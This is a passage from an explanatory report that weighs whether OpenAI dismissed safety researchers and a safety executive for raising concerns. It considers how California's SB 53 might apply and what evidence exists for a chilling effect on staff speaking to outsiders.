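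If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he would have a strong case on motive under SB 53. The remark would show that a report to the board contributed to his dismissal and undermine any claim that OpenAI would have fired him anyway. But SB 53 did not exist in 2024, and poor security does not necessarily break a law, so the general statute may not have covered his memo. His case resembles those of Korbak and Balesni in that OpenAI objected to information a safety researcher had allegedly given to outsiders, and the public never saw enough of it to judge.

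OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. She had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Unlike the October dismissals, this dispute is about whether ordinary workplace misconduct happened, which a court could examine without learning technical secrets. Her concern probably fell outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would have to show that she had reported a suspected violation of some other law.

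Wang has said that she and her colleagues "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". A few disputed cases in less than three years lend her suspicion some support, but they cannot show how often employees lose their jobs for criticizing the company. To estimate that, outsiders would need to know how many employees raised similar concerns and stayed, and how often OpenAI dismisses people who have raised none.

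### Evidence of a chilling effect

Most of the evidence that the October dismissals frightened other employees comes from the three dismissed researchers. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The three wrote in their letter that employees no longer knew which contacts the company permitted. They are well placed to hear about such fears, but they are parties to the dispute, and people who are not afraid have less reason to contact them. METR, which might have noticed a change, declined to comment on the dismissals to NPR, whose report KJZZ published.

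Before the October dismissals, Daniel Kokotajlo had already told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also described the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying teams over what staff could publish. Kokotajlo was a critic who had resigned, and his complaint was about research papers. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

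Some insiders still spoke to a journalist after the dismissals. The Axios report of 24 November on disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic drew on more than two dozen sources. If staff now consider it safer to talk anonymously to a reporter than openly to an evaluator, the dismissals may have moved information away from people who could test it.

OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how many staff used its reporting channels before and after 1 October. METR could also help by reporting whether employees had become less willing to answer its questions, but neither organisation appears to have released this information.
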